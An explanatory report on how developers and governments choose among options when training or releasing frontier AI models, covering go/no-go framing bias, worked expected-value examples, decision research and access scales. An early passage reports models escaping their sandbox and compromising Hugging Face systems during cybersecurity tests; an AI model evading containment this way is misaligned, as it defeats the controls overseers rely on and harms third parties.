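# Choosing the options to compare in a decision to train or release a frontier AI model

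## What is being chosen when a developer trains or releases a model?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability at the time, such as the newest models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The developer has to decide whether to build the model, how to protect it, and who may use it and when. Governments now take part in some of these decisions. Decision analysis is a family of methods for making such choices in an orderly way. The analyst lists the possible courses of action, estimates what each would lead to, and compares them, and so can recommend only an option that is on the list.

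### Models, weights and safeguards

A developer makes a model by training it. Software passes very large amounts of text and other data through a network of simple calculations and gradually adjusts the network's numbers to improve its outputs. The learned numbers are the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model or alter it, for instance by training it further.

Most users have hosted access, which means the model stays on the developer's servers and people reach it through an app or a programming interface (API) that lets their own software send requests and receive answers. The developer can watch for misuse, close an account or withdraw the model. It can also limit access to a few vetted users, or give up this control by publishing the weights for anyone to download.

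Safeguards are measures that reduce harm from a model. Some change the model itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, gives the examples of filtering dangerous material out of the training data and "unlearning", which aims to remove particular knowledge after training. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. Other safeguards operate outside the model, such as classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) and the monitoring of users. These depend on where the model runs, because a filter on the developer's servers can't screen requests to a copy of the weights on someone else's.

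An option is a complete course of action, including what the decision-maker will do as evidence arrives. For example, a developer could release a model through an API that screens for questions about biological weapons, and plan to withdraw the model if testers bypass the screening. The same release without a plan for withdrawal is a different option.

### The points at which someone decides

The first decision is whether to start a training run. The developer commits money and computing power to it before there is a finished model to test.

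Whether to continue a training run is a separate decision, which OpenAI faced publicly in August 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the Hugging Face incident: during internal cybersecurity tests, models running with reduced safeguards got around the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

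That label comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sorts dangerous abilities by threshold. At the "High" threshold, OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model. At "Critical", it requires them during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), arguing for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument with evidence about risk, though OpenAI conceded that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

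Internal use by the developer's own staff and systems comes next and can continue without a public release. It produces evidence as well as exposure to risk. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the pre-deployment tests had missed, so the company paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, April 2026), a review by researchers at Oxford, MIT and other institutions, reports that outsiders know much less about how developers make decisions about internal use than about how they decide on public releases. This gap is serious because developers often use their most advanced systems internally first.

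The next decisions are whether to release the model and, after a limited release, whether to widen access. A developer can also reverse these decisions by narrowing access or recalling the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, follows a similar sequence. It pairs research with containment, internal deployment with alignment tests and close monitoring, and external deployment with protection against misuse and misalignment at scale. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also separates the decisions. Companies that sign it first judge whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), they then commit to deciding whether to continue developing the model, put it on the market, or use it.

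### Five steps from objectives to choice

Choosing among risky courses of action is a much older problem than frontier AI. In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) examined how a society might decide how much risk to accept from a technology. They treated this as a decision problem with five steps, which apply to a frontier model as follows.

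1. State the objectives. A developer may want to prevent catastrophic misuse, help users, earn revenue and learn how the model behaves.
2. Define the alternatives, including "do nothing". For a finished model, doing nothing may mean leaving it in internal use, which is itself a course of action with consequences.
3. Identify the consequences of each alternative, the good ones as well as the harms.
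4. Set values and likelihoods: how good or bad each consequence would be, and how probable it is under each alternative.
5. Choose the alternative that comes out best.

The third step is unusually hard for a general-purpose model, because a risk analyst normally starts from a product's intended use. A general-purpose model has many uses, and other companies build it into products that its developer never sees. Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations do not systematically list even the ways people might misuse their systems.

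The second step receives less attention, but Fischhoff and colleagues concluded that how someone defines the problem, including which options and consequences they consider, is the controlling factor in many decisions about acceptable risk. They also denied that any procedure for choosing between risky alternatives could be free of values. An analyst who leaves out an option has therefore influenced the answer before estimating any probabilities, perhaps without noticing.

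### Acceptable risk depends on the alternatives

People choose between options, and each option has its own risk, costs and benefits. Fischhoff and colleagues define acceptable risk as the risk that comes with the most acceptable option. Whether a model's risk is acceptable therefore depends on the options being compared, not on a fixed level of risk.

In their illustration, option K has a high cost and a low risk, while option L has a low cost and a high risk. Which is better depends on how much extra cost the chooser would accept to reduce risk. Then a third option, M, becomes available and is better than both. The numbers below are illustrative and use an arbitrary scale where lower is better. The last two columns add cost and risk, first for a chooser who weights them equally, then for a more cautious chooser who counts risk double.

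| Option | Cost | Risk | Total, risk counted once | Total, risk counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 80 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| L | 20 | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| M | 15 | 5 | 20 | 25 |

With only K and L available, the less cautious chooser takes L and accepts a risk of 60, while the more cautious one takes K and accepts a risk of 10. They would agree only if both gave risk a weight above 1.2, which favors K, or both gave it a weight below 1.2, which favors L. If M is added, both choose it, and the acceptable risk becomes 5. Their values and the risks of K and L haven't changed, but the less cautious chooser no longer has a reason to accept a risk of 60.

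The developer of a frontier model might at first have two options, a long delay or an immediate release to everybody. A cheap and effective new way of catching misuse could add a third option, a release with less risk. The developer could not then defend the old level of risk by pointing out that it had accepted it a year earlier.

Adding an option can raise the risk a person accepts, even though it lets them do better by their own values. Suppose the new option had a cost of 30 and a risk of 30. The totals would be 60 for the less cautious chooser and 90 for the cautious one, so both would still switch to it. The cautious chooser would now accept a risk of 30 instead of 10 because, by that person's own weights, the lower cost outweighs the added risk.

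Fischhoff and colleagues concluded that no single all-purpose number can express acceptable risk for a society. Some industries nevertheless use fixed numbers. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures preventing safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between limits of this kind, safety regulators commonly ask operators to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable". What is practicable depends on which measures exist and what they cost, so applying this standard still involves comparing alternatives. The outer limits depend less on the alternatives, although whoever sets them presumably has some idea of what safer designs would cost.

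A more troubling objection is that the definition seems to allow any risk, however large, as long as the alternatives look worse. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar danger in current practice. Many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to a baseline such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. If each model adds a little risk and then becomes the baseline for the next, total risk can grow large without any single decision looking reckless. Keeping "do nothing" on the list of options helps, because the developer must then compare the other options with withholding the model. It helps less when competitors release similar models anyway, because the risk under "do nothing" then rises too.

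### Different deciders have different options

A developer has the most options. It can filter the training data, retrain the model, add a classifier, weaken one of the model's abilities, or change who gets access and in what order. But people within the same company face different choices. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigns an internal Safety Advisory Group to recommend safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Others therefore do much of the work of drawing up options before the people with the final say see them.

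A government can mostly permit, restrict or require what a developer does. Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, for example, the European Commission may ask a developer to comply with its legal duties or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may also ask for measures to reduce risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk across the EU. The Commission can examine the model first, because *Article 92* lets it appoint independent experts and request access, including to source code. It cannot retrain the model itself, but Article 93 lets it draw on the developer's knowledge of possible remedies. The developer may offer commitments in a structured dialogue, and the Commission may make them binding and close the matter.

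In June 2026 the American government used a blunter restriction, ordering Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). Anthropic still had to choose how to carry out the order, and it disabled both models for every customer (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). By 1 July the Commerce Department had allowed the models to return (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*).

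Companies other than the developer also make decisions about a model. OpenAI's October 2026 policy paper distinguishes developers from inference providers, which host and run models, and from deployers, which offer models or applications to end users. An inference provider can refuse a customer, and a deployer can choose a different model or keep this one away from sensitive tasks. Two analysts could agree on every fact and value and still recommend different options because one works for a developer and the other for a regulator. An analyst therefore has to state whose decision it is before anyone can judge whether the list of options is complete.

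### How little testing the methods have had

Once the options are on the table, the decider needs criteria for comparing them. Ziosi and colleagues treat this as a task separate from judging whether a risk is acceptable, and their examples of the alternatives are deployment, delay, restriction and additional mitigation. They describe four established techniques:

- Cost-benefit analysis adds up the expected gains and losses of each option.
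- A decision tree lays out choices and their possible results in sequence, with a value for each outcome.
- Multi-criteria decision analysis scores the options on several criteria at once and gives each criterion a weight.
- Robust decision making, common in planning for climate change and disasters, tries each option against many possible futures and several measures of success.

Ziosi and colleagues conclude that the suitability of these techniques for frontier AI "remains largely untested" and depends heavily on context. They particularly doubt cost-benefit analysis because it is poorly suited to deep uncertainty, effects on public goods, and harms that are hard to measure, all of which are central concerns with frontier models. Some developers do refer to benefits in their safety frameworks. Meta pairs its risk assessments with benefit assessments, and Anthropic weighs risks and benefits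 when it defines standards for deployment. Ziosi and colleagues call such references limited, and they do not settle which method could support trade-offs under so much uncertainty.

Developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, such as OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels. Crossing a threshold triggers safeguards or a halt. Thresholds are useful because a company can set them before commercial pressure builds, and outsiders can check whether it kept to them. But a model's capabilities are only a proxy for harm, which also depends on who might misuse the model and what protections exist elsewhere. A threshold can also rule out an option without showing which remaining option is best.

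Some of the information needed for a fuller comparison is beginning to appear. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, commits the company to estimating, before deployment, the severity and probability of harm from cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its work on harmful manipulation is still at an early stage. Such estimates belong to the fourth of the five steps, and to compare options a developer would need them for each alternative, along with estimates of the benefits. All four techniques that Ziosi and colleagues describe compare options that somebody has already thought of, so they presuppose the second step.

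## How does a bare go/no-go question bias the result?

People often frame the decision as a go/no-go question, such as "Should we release this model?" The analyst then compares one form of release with no release. An invented example shows how this can lead to a worse decision.

### A worked example

A developer has finished a model and is considering general release through a public app and API. The benefits would be worth 100, in arbitrary units. General release also has a probability p of leading to a disaster that does 4,000 units of harm. The expected value of release (the probability-weighted average outcome) is therefore 100 − 4,000p. Withholding the model is worth 0, at least for now.

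Release is better than withholding if 4,000p is less than 100, that is, if p is below 2.5%. A team with only these two options could spend months arguing about whether p is below 2.5%.

Now suppose somebody suggests selected-first access, in which vetted users, such as defenders of computer networks, get the model before the public. The wait reduces the benefits from 100 to 90. The expected harm falls to a quarter, or 1,000p, because the defenders can repair weaknesses before attackers have the model. Selected-first access is therefore worth 90 − 1,000p. In all three options, p still means the chance of disaster under general release, so each row of the table compares the options for an equally dangerous model.

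| p | General release | Withholding | Selected-first access | Choice between the first two | Loss against the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 92 | 0 | 88 | Release | 0 |
| 1% | 60 | 0 | 80 | Release | 20 |
| 2% | 20 | 0 | 70 | Release | 50 |
| 2.5% | 0 | 0 | 65 | Tie | 65 |
| 3% | −20 | 0 | 60 | Withhold | 60 |
| 5% | −100 | 0 | 40 | Withhold | 40 |
| 10% | −300 | 0 | −10 | Withhold | 0 |

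Selected-first access is best whenever p is between about 0.33% and 9%, so the dispute over 2.5% didn't affect which option to choose. Someone who puts p at 1% and someone who puts it at 5% would disagree in a go/no-go meeting, but they would pick the same option from the longer list.

A two-way choice can be too permissive or too cautious. At 2%, the developer releases the model to everyone and accepts an expected harm of 80, when selected-first access would have cut it to 20 for a small loss of benefits. At 3%, the developer withholds the model and gives up an option worth 60. The loss is greatest at 2.5%, where release and withholding are equally good and choosing between them is hardest.

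With these numbers, the range of p in which the framing is too cautious is three times as wide as the range in which it is too permissive. But go/no-go isn't a cautious framing in general, because a developer whose models nearly all have a p between 0.33% and 2.5% would nearly always err towards release.

A third option can be useful even if it is worse than selected-first access. When p is 2.5%, the other two options are both worth 0, so a third is useful if it is worth more than 0 at that point. It will be if it keeps a larger share of the benefits than of the expected harm. Selected-first access meets this condition because it keeps 90% of the benefits and 25% of the harm. An option that kept 20% of the benefits and 25% of the harm would not be best at any value of p, so the analyst could safely leave it out.

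### Withholding is rarely worth exactly zero

A withheld model still exists, and the developer's staff may be using it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that models can be dangerous before public deployment. Thieves might also steal the weights. Holden Karnofsky led the February 2026 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argues that if the best-resourced states made weights a top target, the protection needed would be so extreme that a fast-moving AI company could not adopt it in the near term.

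Rivals are a further source of risk. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the revised policy on what might happen if one developer paused and others did not: "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, and nobody has measured the effect. But it would be odd to assume that the effect is exactly zero, as an analyst does by scoring "withhold" as 0.

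Suppose withholding is worth −8. General release is then better than withholding up to a p of 2.7% instead of 2.5%, and selected-first access is better up to 9.8% instead of 9%. These changes are small, but a value of −100 would raise the limit for general release to 5%, so people who favour release have a reason to exaggerate the dangers of withholding.

The −8 should include only harm that withholding adds. If thieves are equally likely to steal the weights whether or not the model is publicly released, and would do the same damage, theft lowers every score by the same amount and the 2.5% does not change. Theft counts specifically against withholding if it would leave criminals with a model that defenders lack. Withholding can also be worth more than zero, for instance if the developer uses the model internally for safety research.

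Risks that are the same whether the developer releases or withholds the model still deserve attention, because another option might reduce them. For example, the developer could protect the weights better before anyone uses the model, even internally. An analyst who has scored "no" as zero has no reason to look for such an option.

### The default option and the burden of proof

The default option is what happens if no decision is reached. When there are only two options, the default determines which side has to prove its case. A go/no-go choice therefore tends to favour existing technologies over new ones, because an existing technology stays in use unless critics show that it is too dangerous, while a new one waits until its supporters show that it is safe enough.

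In the example, suppose the evidence shows only that p is between 1% and 5%. The decision then depends on whether the model is already public. The developer withholds a new model because its supporters can't show that p is below 2.5%, but leaves the same model public if it was already released, because its critics can't show that p is above 2.5%.

For the new model, selected-first access is best at every value from 1% to 5%, so nobody needs to settle who bears the burden of proof. The remedy is weaker for a model that is already public, because attackers would have had time with it before the developer could narrow access to vetted users.

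Inconclusive evidence shaped a real decision in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. According to Karnofsky, the company felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large effort that included a randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls the gap between these two positions a "grey zone" and expects developers to spend a long time in it. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that a model would clearly cross.

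Anthropic's revised policy also changed the default. Williams and Freund explain that under the old policy, the company planned a high level of safeguards and would lower them only if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now starts from a lower level, and will adopt stronger safeguards if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. For future models, though, if it is unsure what competitors are doing, it now defaults to the weaker safeguards instead of the stronger ones.

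### A costly "no" puts pressure on the people who judge the evidence

The people who test a model know how their findings will affect the decision. In the two-way choice, a report that p is 3% instead of 2% stops the release, and the developer loses all 100 in benefits. If selected-first access is also an option, the same report changes nothing, because that option is best at both values. A report that p is 1% instead of 0.2% does change the decision, from general release to selected-first access, but the developer loses only 10 in benefits. The testers therefore have less reason to understate p when selected-first access is an option.

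Karnofsky describes this pressure from inside Anthropic. The old policy contained two high thresholds, one for helping to make weapons of mass destruction and one for speeding up AI research. If the company declared that a model had crossed either, it would have to pause or slow development and deployment unless much stronger safeguards were ready. Karnofsky felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. Williams and Freund report that part of the company's case for changing the policy was that the severe consequences of crossing a threshold gave it an incentive not to declare a crossing, which could have given a misleading picture of the risk.

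The ASL-3 safeguards were demanding, but Anthropic could build them and still release its models, and it activated them on inconclusive evidence. At the higher thresholds, however, Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready in time, so the rule amounted to a halt or something close to one, such as offering models only in very limited settings.

This fits the idea that a workable middle option makes bad news easier to report, but it is weak evidence. It comes from one insider at one company, who was defending a change he had spent about a year promoting, and the thresholds also differed in other ways.

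### Disagreement about how to release can look like disagreement about danger

Votes in a go/no-go meeting are hard to interpret. Two advisers, Ana and Ben, might agree that p is 2% but prefer different options. Ana trusts the vetting of selected users, so she values selected-first access at 70 and general release at 20. Ben expects the vetting to fail and selected-first access to reduce the expected harm only from 4,000p to 3,900p. He therefore values selected-first access at 12 and prefers general release.

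If the question is simply whether to release the model, Ben votes yes. Ana might vote no, hoping that a refusal will lead to selected-first access. Their colleagues naturally conclude that Ana thinks the model is more dangerous than Ben does. They order more tests of the model, although Ana and Ben already agree about it and disagree only about the vetting. A trial of the vetting would have been more useful.

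Ana could also vote yes, because general release at 20 is better than nothing. Her vote would then match Ben's and hide their disagreement. Either way, the meeting's chair can't tell from the votes what the advisers believe about p.

### How often do organisations consider more than one option?

The worked example shows that leaving out options can lead to a worse decision, but not how often people leave them out. The best-known figures come from *Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999), a study of 356 decisions in medium to large organisations in the United States and Canada, including companies, public agencies and nonprofits. The decisions covered matters such as new products, equipment, staffing and mergers. Managers developed multiple options in fewer than 20% of the decisions. When they did, the success rate was 70%, compared with 56% otherwise.

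A senior executive usually suggested a recent decision to Nutt and supplied documents about it. Nutt then interviewed the person responsible and a second participant separately, summarised the steps they had taken, and revised the summary until both agreed. He kept only the cases in which the accounts matched and contained enough detail. The second participant and a third person who knew about the decision reported whether the organisation had put the decision to use, and did so again two years later.

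One of Nutt's cases shows how focusing on a single option can keep decision-makers from looking for others. An outside company offered an air-conditioning manufacturer a licence to sell a solar heat pump if the manufacturer developed a key component, the heat wheel. The manufacturer searched for a suitable material for eight years without finding one. Its chief executive never tried to redesign the pump without the wheel or to find another way to provide efficient heating and cooling. Nutt suggests that a broader question, such as how to find a product that complements the air-conditioning business, would have widened the search.

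Nutt's measure of success limits what the study can show about frontier AI. He counted a decision as a success if the organisation put it to use and kept using it. A merger succeeded once the companies had completed it, whether or not it was wise. By this standard, a developer that released a dangerous model and kept it on the market for two years would have succeeded, and one that sensibly cancelled a release would have failed. Nutt reports that the decisions in use also tended to score well on value, but he got those scores from the participants.

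The study is also observational. Managers who develop several options may have more time, better staff or less contentious problems, and they may do other things well. In the same data, decisions were more likely to last two years when managers set a clear objective than when they began with a ready-made idea. The size of the gap is also uncertain. If about 70 of the decisions had multiple options, the most that "fewer than 20%" allows, a rough calculation puts the true gap between 2 and 26 percentage points. The study is therefore stronger evidence that most managers considered only one option than of how much considering several helps.

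### Experiments on forgotten alternatives

Experiments can avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning people to different versions of a question. In *Opportunity Cost Neglect*, Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues (2009) tested whether people deciding how to spend money consider the opportunity cost, which is the value of whatever they give up by making a choice. The researchers asked 150 students to imagine buying a DVD for $14.99. Some chose between "buy" and "not buy", while the others chose between buying and keeping the $14.99 for other purchases. The two versions mean the same thing, but 75% were willing to buy in the first and 55% in the second.

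Further experiments tested whether the effect held with real money and after more thought. In one, 88 students who had each just earned $10 chose between a $10 mug and a $3.99 mug. Reminding them that the cheaper mug would leave them $6.01 raised the share choosing it from 40% to 60%, although this result was only just statistically significant. In another, some of the 235 students had to list the advantages and disadvantages of two stereos before choosing, which did not reduce the effect of the reminder. Only 13% of students without a reminder mentioned other things they could buy, compared with 30% of those who had one.

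The stereo experiment is the closest to what happens in organisations. A team can study the risks and benefits of release thoroughly and still not think of a different kind of release. Frederick and colleagues also cite a 1993 study in which people could ask questions before deciding whether to do something, such as see a film while visiting a foreign city. Almost all their questions were about the film rather than what else they might do.

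Having more to lose does not seem to help either. Plantinga (2015) reported five experiments in which reminders influenced poor people as much as rich people, although poor people can less easily afford a mistaken purchase.

Later research found a smaller effect. *Opportunity cost neglect* (Maguire, Persson and Tinghög, 2023) combined 39 experiments with about 12,000 participants and estimated an average effect of 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 0.45 to 0.85 in the original study. Without the original experiments, which were clear outliers, the estimate was 0.16. An effect of that size would lower the share of people buying the DVD from 75% to about 69%, rather than to the 55% found in the original study.

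Most of the experiments concerned hypothetical consumer purchases, and only one involved real stakes. On public policy, one study found no effect, another a moderate effect and a third quite a large one. Maguire and colleagues also mention research suggesting that people under external constraints may overestimate what they are giving up. Applying any of these percentages to a developer's board would be unwise, because the board has weeks to prepare and staff whose job is to raise objections. The more modest conclusion is that people often judge the option in front of them without looking for others, and that a few words can change this.

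The wording also affects which option people overlook. In the DVD experiment, the question was whether to buy, and the reminder reduced buying. If the same habit applies to decisions about frontier models, "Should we release?" would favour release and "Should we pause?" would favour a pause. In *Choices and Opportunities*, Jones and colleagues (1998) ran four studies comparing questions like "Should I move to New York?" with questions like "Should I move to New York or stay in Chicago?". College students framed many of their own decisions in the first way, as a single opportunity, and encouraging them to adopt one framing or the other could change their preferences.

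### The case for go/no-go rules

Go/no-go rules have advantages. They are easy to understand, and outsiders can check whether a company released a model more easily than whether it considered the right alternatives. The rules are also quick to apply. If a model has just broken out of its test environment, staff need the authority to stop it without first comparing several options.

Go/no-go questions are appealing partly because they seem to offer a final answer. In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff wrote that the acceptable level of risk may be the most widely sought quantity in managing hazardous technologies, because a technology below that level could continue without further worry.

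A strict rule can also help a company get safety work done. Karnofsky believes that without something very much like its old policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). The work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and a public commitment gave them a common goal. He is unsure whether this particular goal deserved so much effort. Williams and Freund add that a promise to pause made it more damaging to Anthropic's reputation to release a model without adequate safeguards. An actual pause would also have credibly signaled that Anthropic thought the risks were serious.

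A longer list has its own weakness because it requires more estimates. In the worked example, adding selected-first access raises the value of p above which the developer withholds the model from 2.5% to 9%. This helps only if the vetting works. Suppose p is 5% and the developer expects selected-first access to be worth 40, but the vetting is flawed and the expected harm is really 3,000p. The option is then worth −60, and the developer would have done better to withhold the model. A longer list also lets someone who wants a release add more versions of "go", and it gives optimists more numbers to adjust than a simple rule would.

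The claim that go/no-go rules are hard to water down has less support. Anthropic's old policy contained an escape clause, and the company dropped the implied commitment to pause before it had to act on it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes this as abandoning a commitment not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. But the rule made the retreat visible, and Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in the company's commitments as a result.

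Exceptions inside an organisation can be much less visible. NASA had a formal system for deciding whether a space shuttle was ready to launch, in which contractors certified readiness in writing and successively higher levels of management reviewed it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that this system had failed before the launch that killed seven astronauts in January 1986. NASA had imposed a launch constraint in July 1985 after damage to the O-rings, the rubber seals in the rocket boosters. A project manager then waived the constraint for six flights in a row, and the senior officials responsible for the launch knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers.

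The evening before the launch, the company that made the boosters recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Its management then reversed the recommendation, although its engineers still objected. The engineers had in effect proposed a third option, waiting for warmer weather. The officials who made the final decision did not know about the original recommendation or the continuing objections. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

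### Is a final yes or no enough?

Defenders of a longer list can reply that a go/no-go question suits the final authorisation of an option, but not the analysis that selects it. The analysts would compare everything on the list and recommend one option, such as giving selected users access first under a particular system of vetting. The people with authority would then ask whether that option is ready, including whether the checks on users are working and whether the testers have finished. These questions have clear answers that an outsider could verify.

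This division of work keeps most of the advantages of a simple rule, but it can still select a worse option if the evidence changes between the two steps. Suppose the analysts estimate p at 0.2% and recommend general release, which is the best option at that value. Late tests then raise the estimate to 2%. General release is still worth 20, so it passes a final check that compares it only with withholding. Selected-first access is now worth 70, but the check doesn't include it.

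The authorisers therefore need to see the next-best option and the conditions under which it would become the best. They also need to hear objections directly. The shuttle launch was also a carefully specified plan submitted for final authorisation, and the people who authorised it had no chance to weigh the engineers' alternative.

A refusal should also lead to a named option. If "no" means losing the whole release, testers come under pressure again at the last step, however thorough the earlier analysis was. If "no" means moving to selected-first access, the developer in the example gives up 10 in benefits instead of 100, so a refusal becomes easier to make and defend.

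The reply does not apply to rules that a company adopts years in advance, such as the thresholds in safety frameworks, because the company may not yet know which options it will have. But it can still write the rule so that crossing a threshold excludes the options that have become too dangerous and leaves the safer ones open, including withholding the model.

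## How is a full list of options drawn up?

In the worked example, somebody happened to suggest selected-first access, but an analyst can't count on that. According to *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026), a paper on methods for strategic decisions, the decision-makers or the researchers often define the alternatives in advance or take them from earlier literature.

### People overlook most of their own options

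*Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) reports five studies of how well people find options for decisions that matter to them. In the first, more than 200 students listed every way they could think of to get more out of an internship. They were then shown a master list of 31 ways, such as asking a supervisor for a specific project, and ticked those they would find useful. On average, the students had thought of 6.66 options and ticked another 11.27 (Keeney, 2021), so they had found about 37% of the options they themselves considered useful.

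The students' own ideas were, on the whole, no better than the ones they had missed. The researchers asked the students to rank all their options by how likely they were to use them. On average, 1.86 of a student's top five, again 37%, came from the student's own list. Only 44% of the students had found their top option unaided.

Because ticking an option is easier than thinking of one, some students may have ticked options they would never take, which would make the 37% figure too low. But that would not explain why so many of the missed options ended up at the top of the rankings.

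The other four studies tested a remedy, which was to use people's objectives as prompts, and found that it raised both the number and the quality of the options they created. Siebert and Keeney, in *Entscheidungen* (2020), recount a later experiment in which students had to find a title for a thesis. Undergraduates who had objectives as prompts did about as well as master's and doctoral students who had none. Siebert's 2016 paper, *Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?*, reports that prompts improved the options at every level of experience, so a developer shouldn't assume that its specialists can do without them.

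### Deriving options from objectives

Keeney blames the gap on the order in which people think. They look for a solution, and if the first one seems good enough they stop. He recommends starting from the objectives instead, because any course of action that serves at least one of them is worth writing down. The method has five steps:

1. State the decision so that it doesn't begin with "whether". "Decide whether to release the model" leaves open what happens otherwise. "Decide how to make the model available, to whom and when" does not.
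2. List the objectives.
3. Take each objective alone and ask what would achieve it.
4. Take the objectives in pairs, then in larger groups.
5. Combine features of the options found so far.

Here is how this might go for a finished frontier model, with the four objectives from the start of this report.

| Objectives considered | Options they suggest |
|---|---|
| Prevent catastrophic misuse | Keep the model for staff; remove its dangerous abilities; wait for stronger safeguards |
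| Help users | Open it to everybody now; publish the weights |
| Earn revenue | Sell API access; sell to a few large customers |
| Learn how the model behaves | Let outside researchers examine it; run a small trial |
| Prevent misuse and help users | Give network defenders the model first; give the public a version without the dangerous abilities |
| Prevent misuse and learn | Let researchers fine-tune the model (train it further) on the developer's own servers |
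| All four | Start with defenders and researchers, then sell the public a version with extra safeguards |

The options in the first four rows may be worth writing down even though each serves one objective and ignores the rest. *Effects of Solution Elicitation Aids and Need for Cognition* (Butler, Scherer and Reiter-Palmon, 2003) describes an experiment in which 120 students read about a lawyer who had turned down her supervisor's advances and then received worse assignments. Some students saw two conflicting objectives one after the other, some saw both at once, and some saw neither. Those who saw them one at a time produced more solutions, more kinds of solution and more effective ones. Seeing both together may be more efficient, because fewer of the resulting ideas are useless. A team could take the objectives one at a time if it has a week, but might start with the pairs if it has only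 an afternoon.

Some objectives matter only because they help achieve other objectives. Keeping the weights secure, for example, helps prevent misuse. Keeney would use these "means objectives" to come up with options but leave them out when scoring, because the analyst would otherwise count the same benefit twice.

The method depends on a good list of objectives, and people are no better at producing one. When Keeney and colleagues asked 295 MBA students for their objectives in choosing an internship, the students listed 6.4 on average and then recognised 20.1 on a master list. They rated the ones they had forgotten as highly as their own. Giving people the names of categories helped, and so did challenging them to do better while warning them that important objectives were missing (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*). For a frontier model, the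 categories might include users, victims of misuse, competitors, governments and the developer's own future choices. The last is easy to forget, and thinking about it can lead to options that keep the weights under the developer's control.

Keeney asks group members to write down their ideas separately before they meet, because the first person to speak influences everyone else. He used this method in a workshop on evacuating large buildings after the September 2001 attacks. More than 30 specialists, including firefighters and architects, first listed 221 ideas from their own knowledge. After drawing up objectives, they added 179 more. They then assessed 37 of the new ideas, and some of the most useful and feasible ones had been unknown to the group. But no comparison group spent an extra day working without objectives, so some of the 179 ideas may have come from having more time.

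### What the existing scales of access leave out

An analyst of AI releases can also borrow options from published scales of access. In 2023 Irene Solaiman described release as a gradient instead of a choice between open and closed. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) summarises its steps, which run from a model that nobody outside the developer can use to one that is completely public. The steps in between are releases that widen in stages, models that people use through a hosted service or an API, and models whose weights they can download. Each step towards openness leaves the developer with less control.

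The gradient improved on "open or closed", but a single line can't represent everything a developer decides. Staged release is a choice about timing and can be combined with API access, a choice about the channel, so a release that uses both has no single place on the line.

Brammer (2023), in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, built on the gradient for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Her scale has seven levels:

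- Level 0: nobody outside the developer has access.
- Level 1: the developer publishes a technical paper.
- Level 2: users get answers through an API.
- Level 3: the API also reveals something of how the model works or was trained.
- Level 4: people who register or apply can download the model.
- Level 5: anyone can download it, though the developer may withhold some components.
- Level 6: everything is public.

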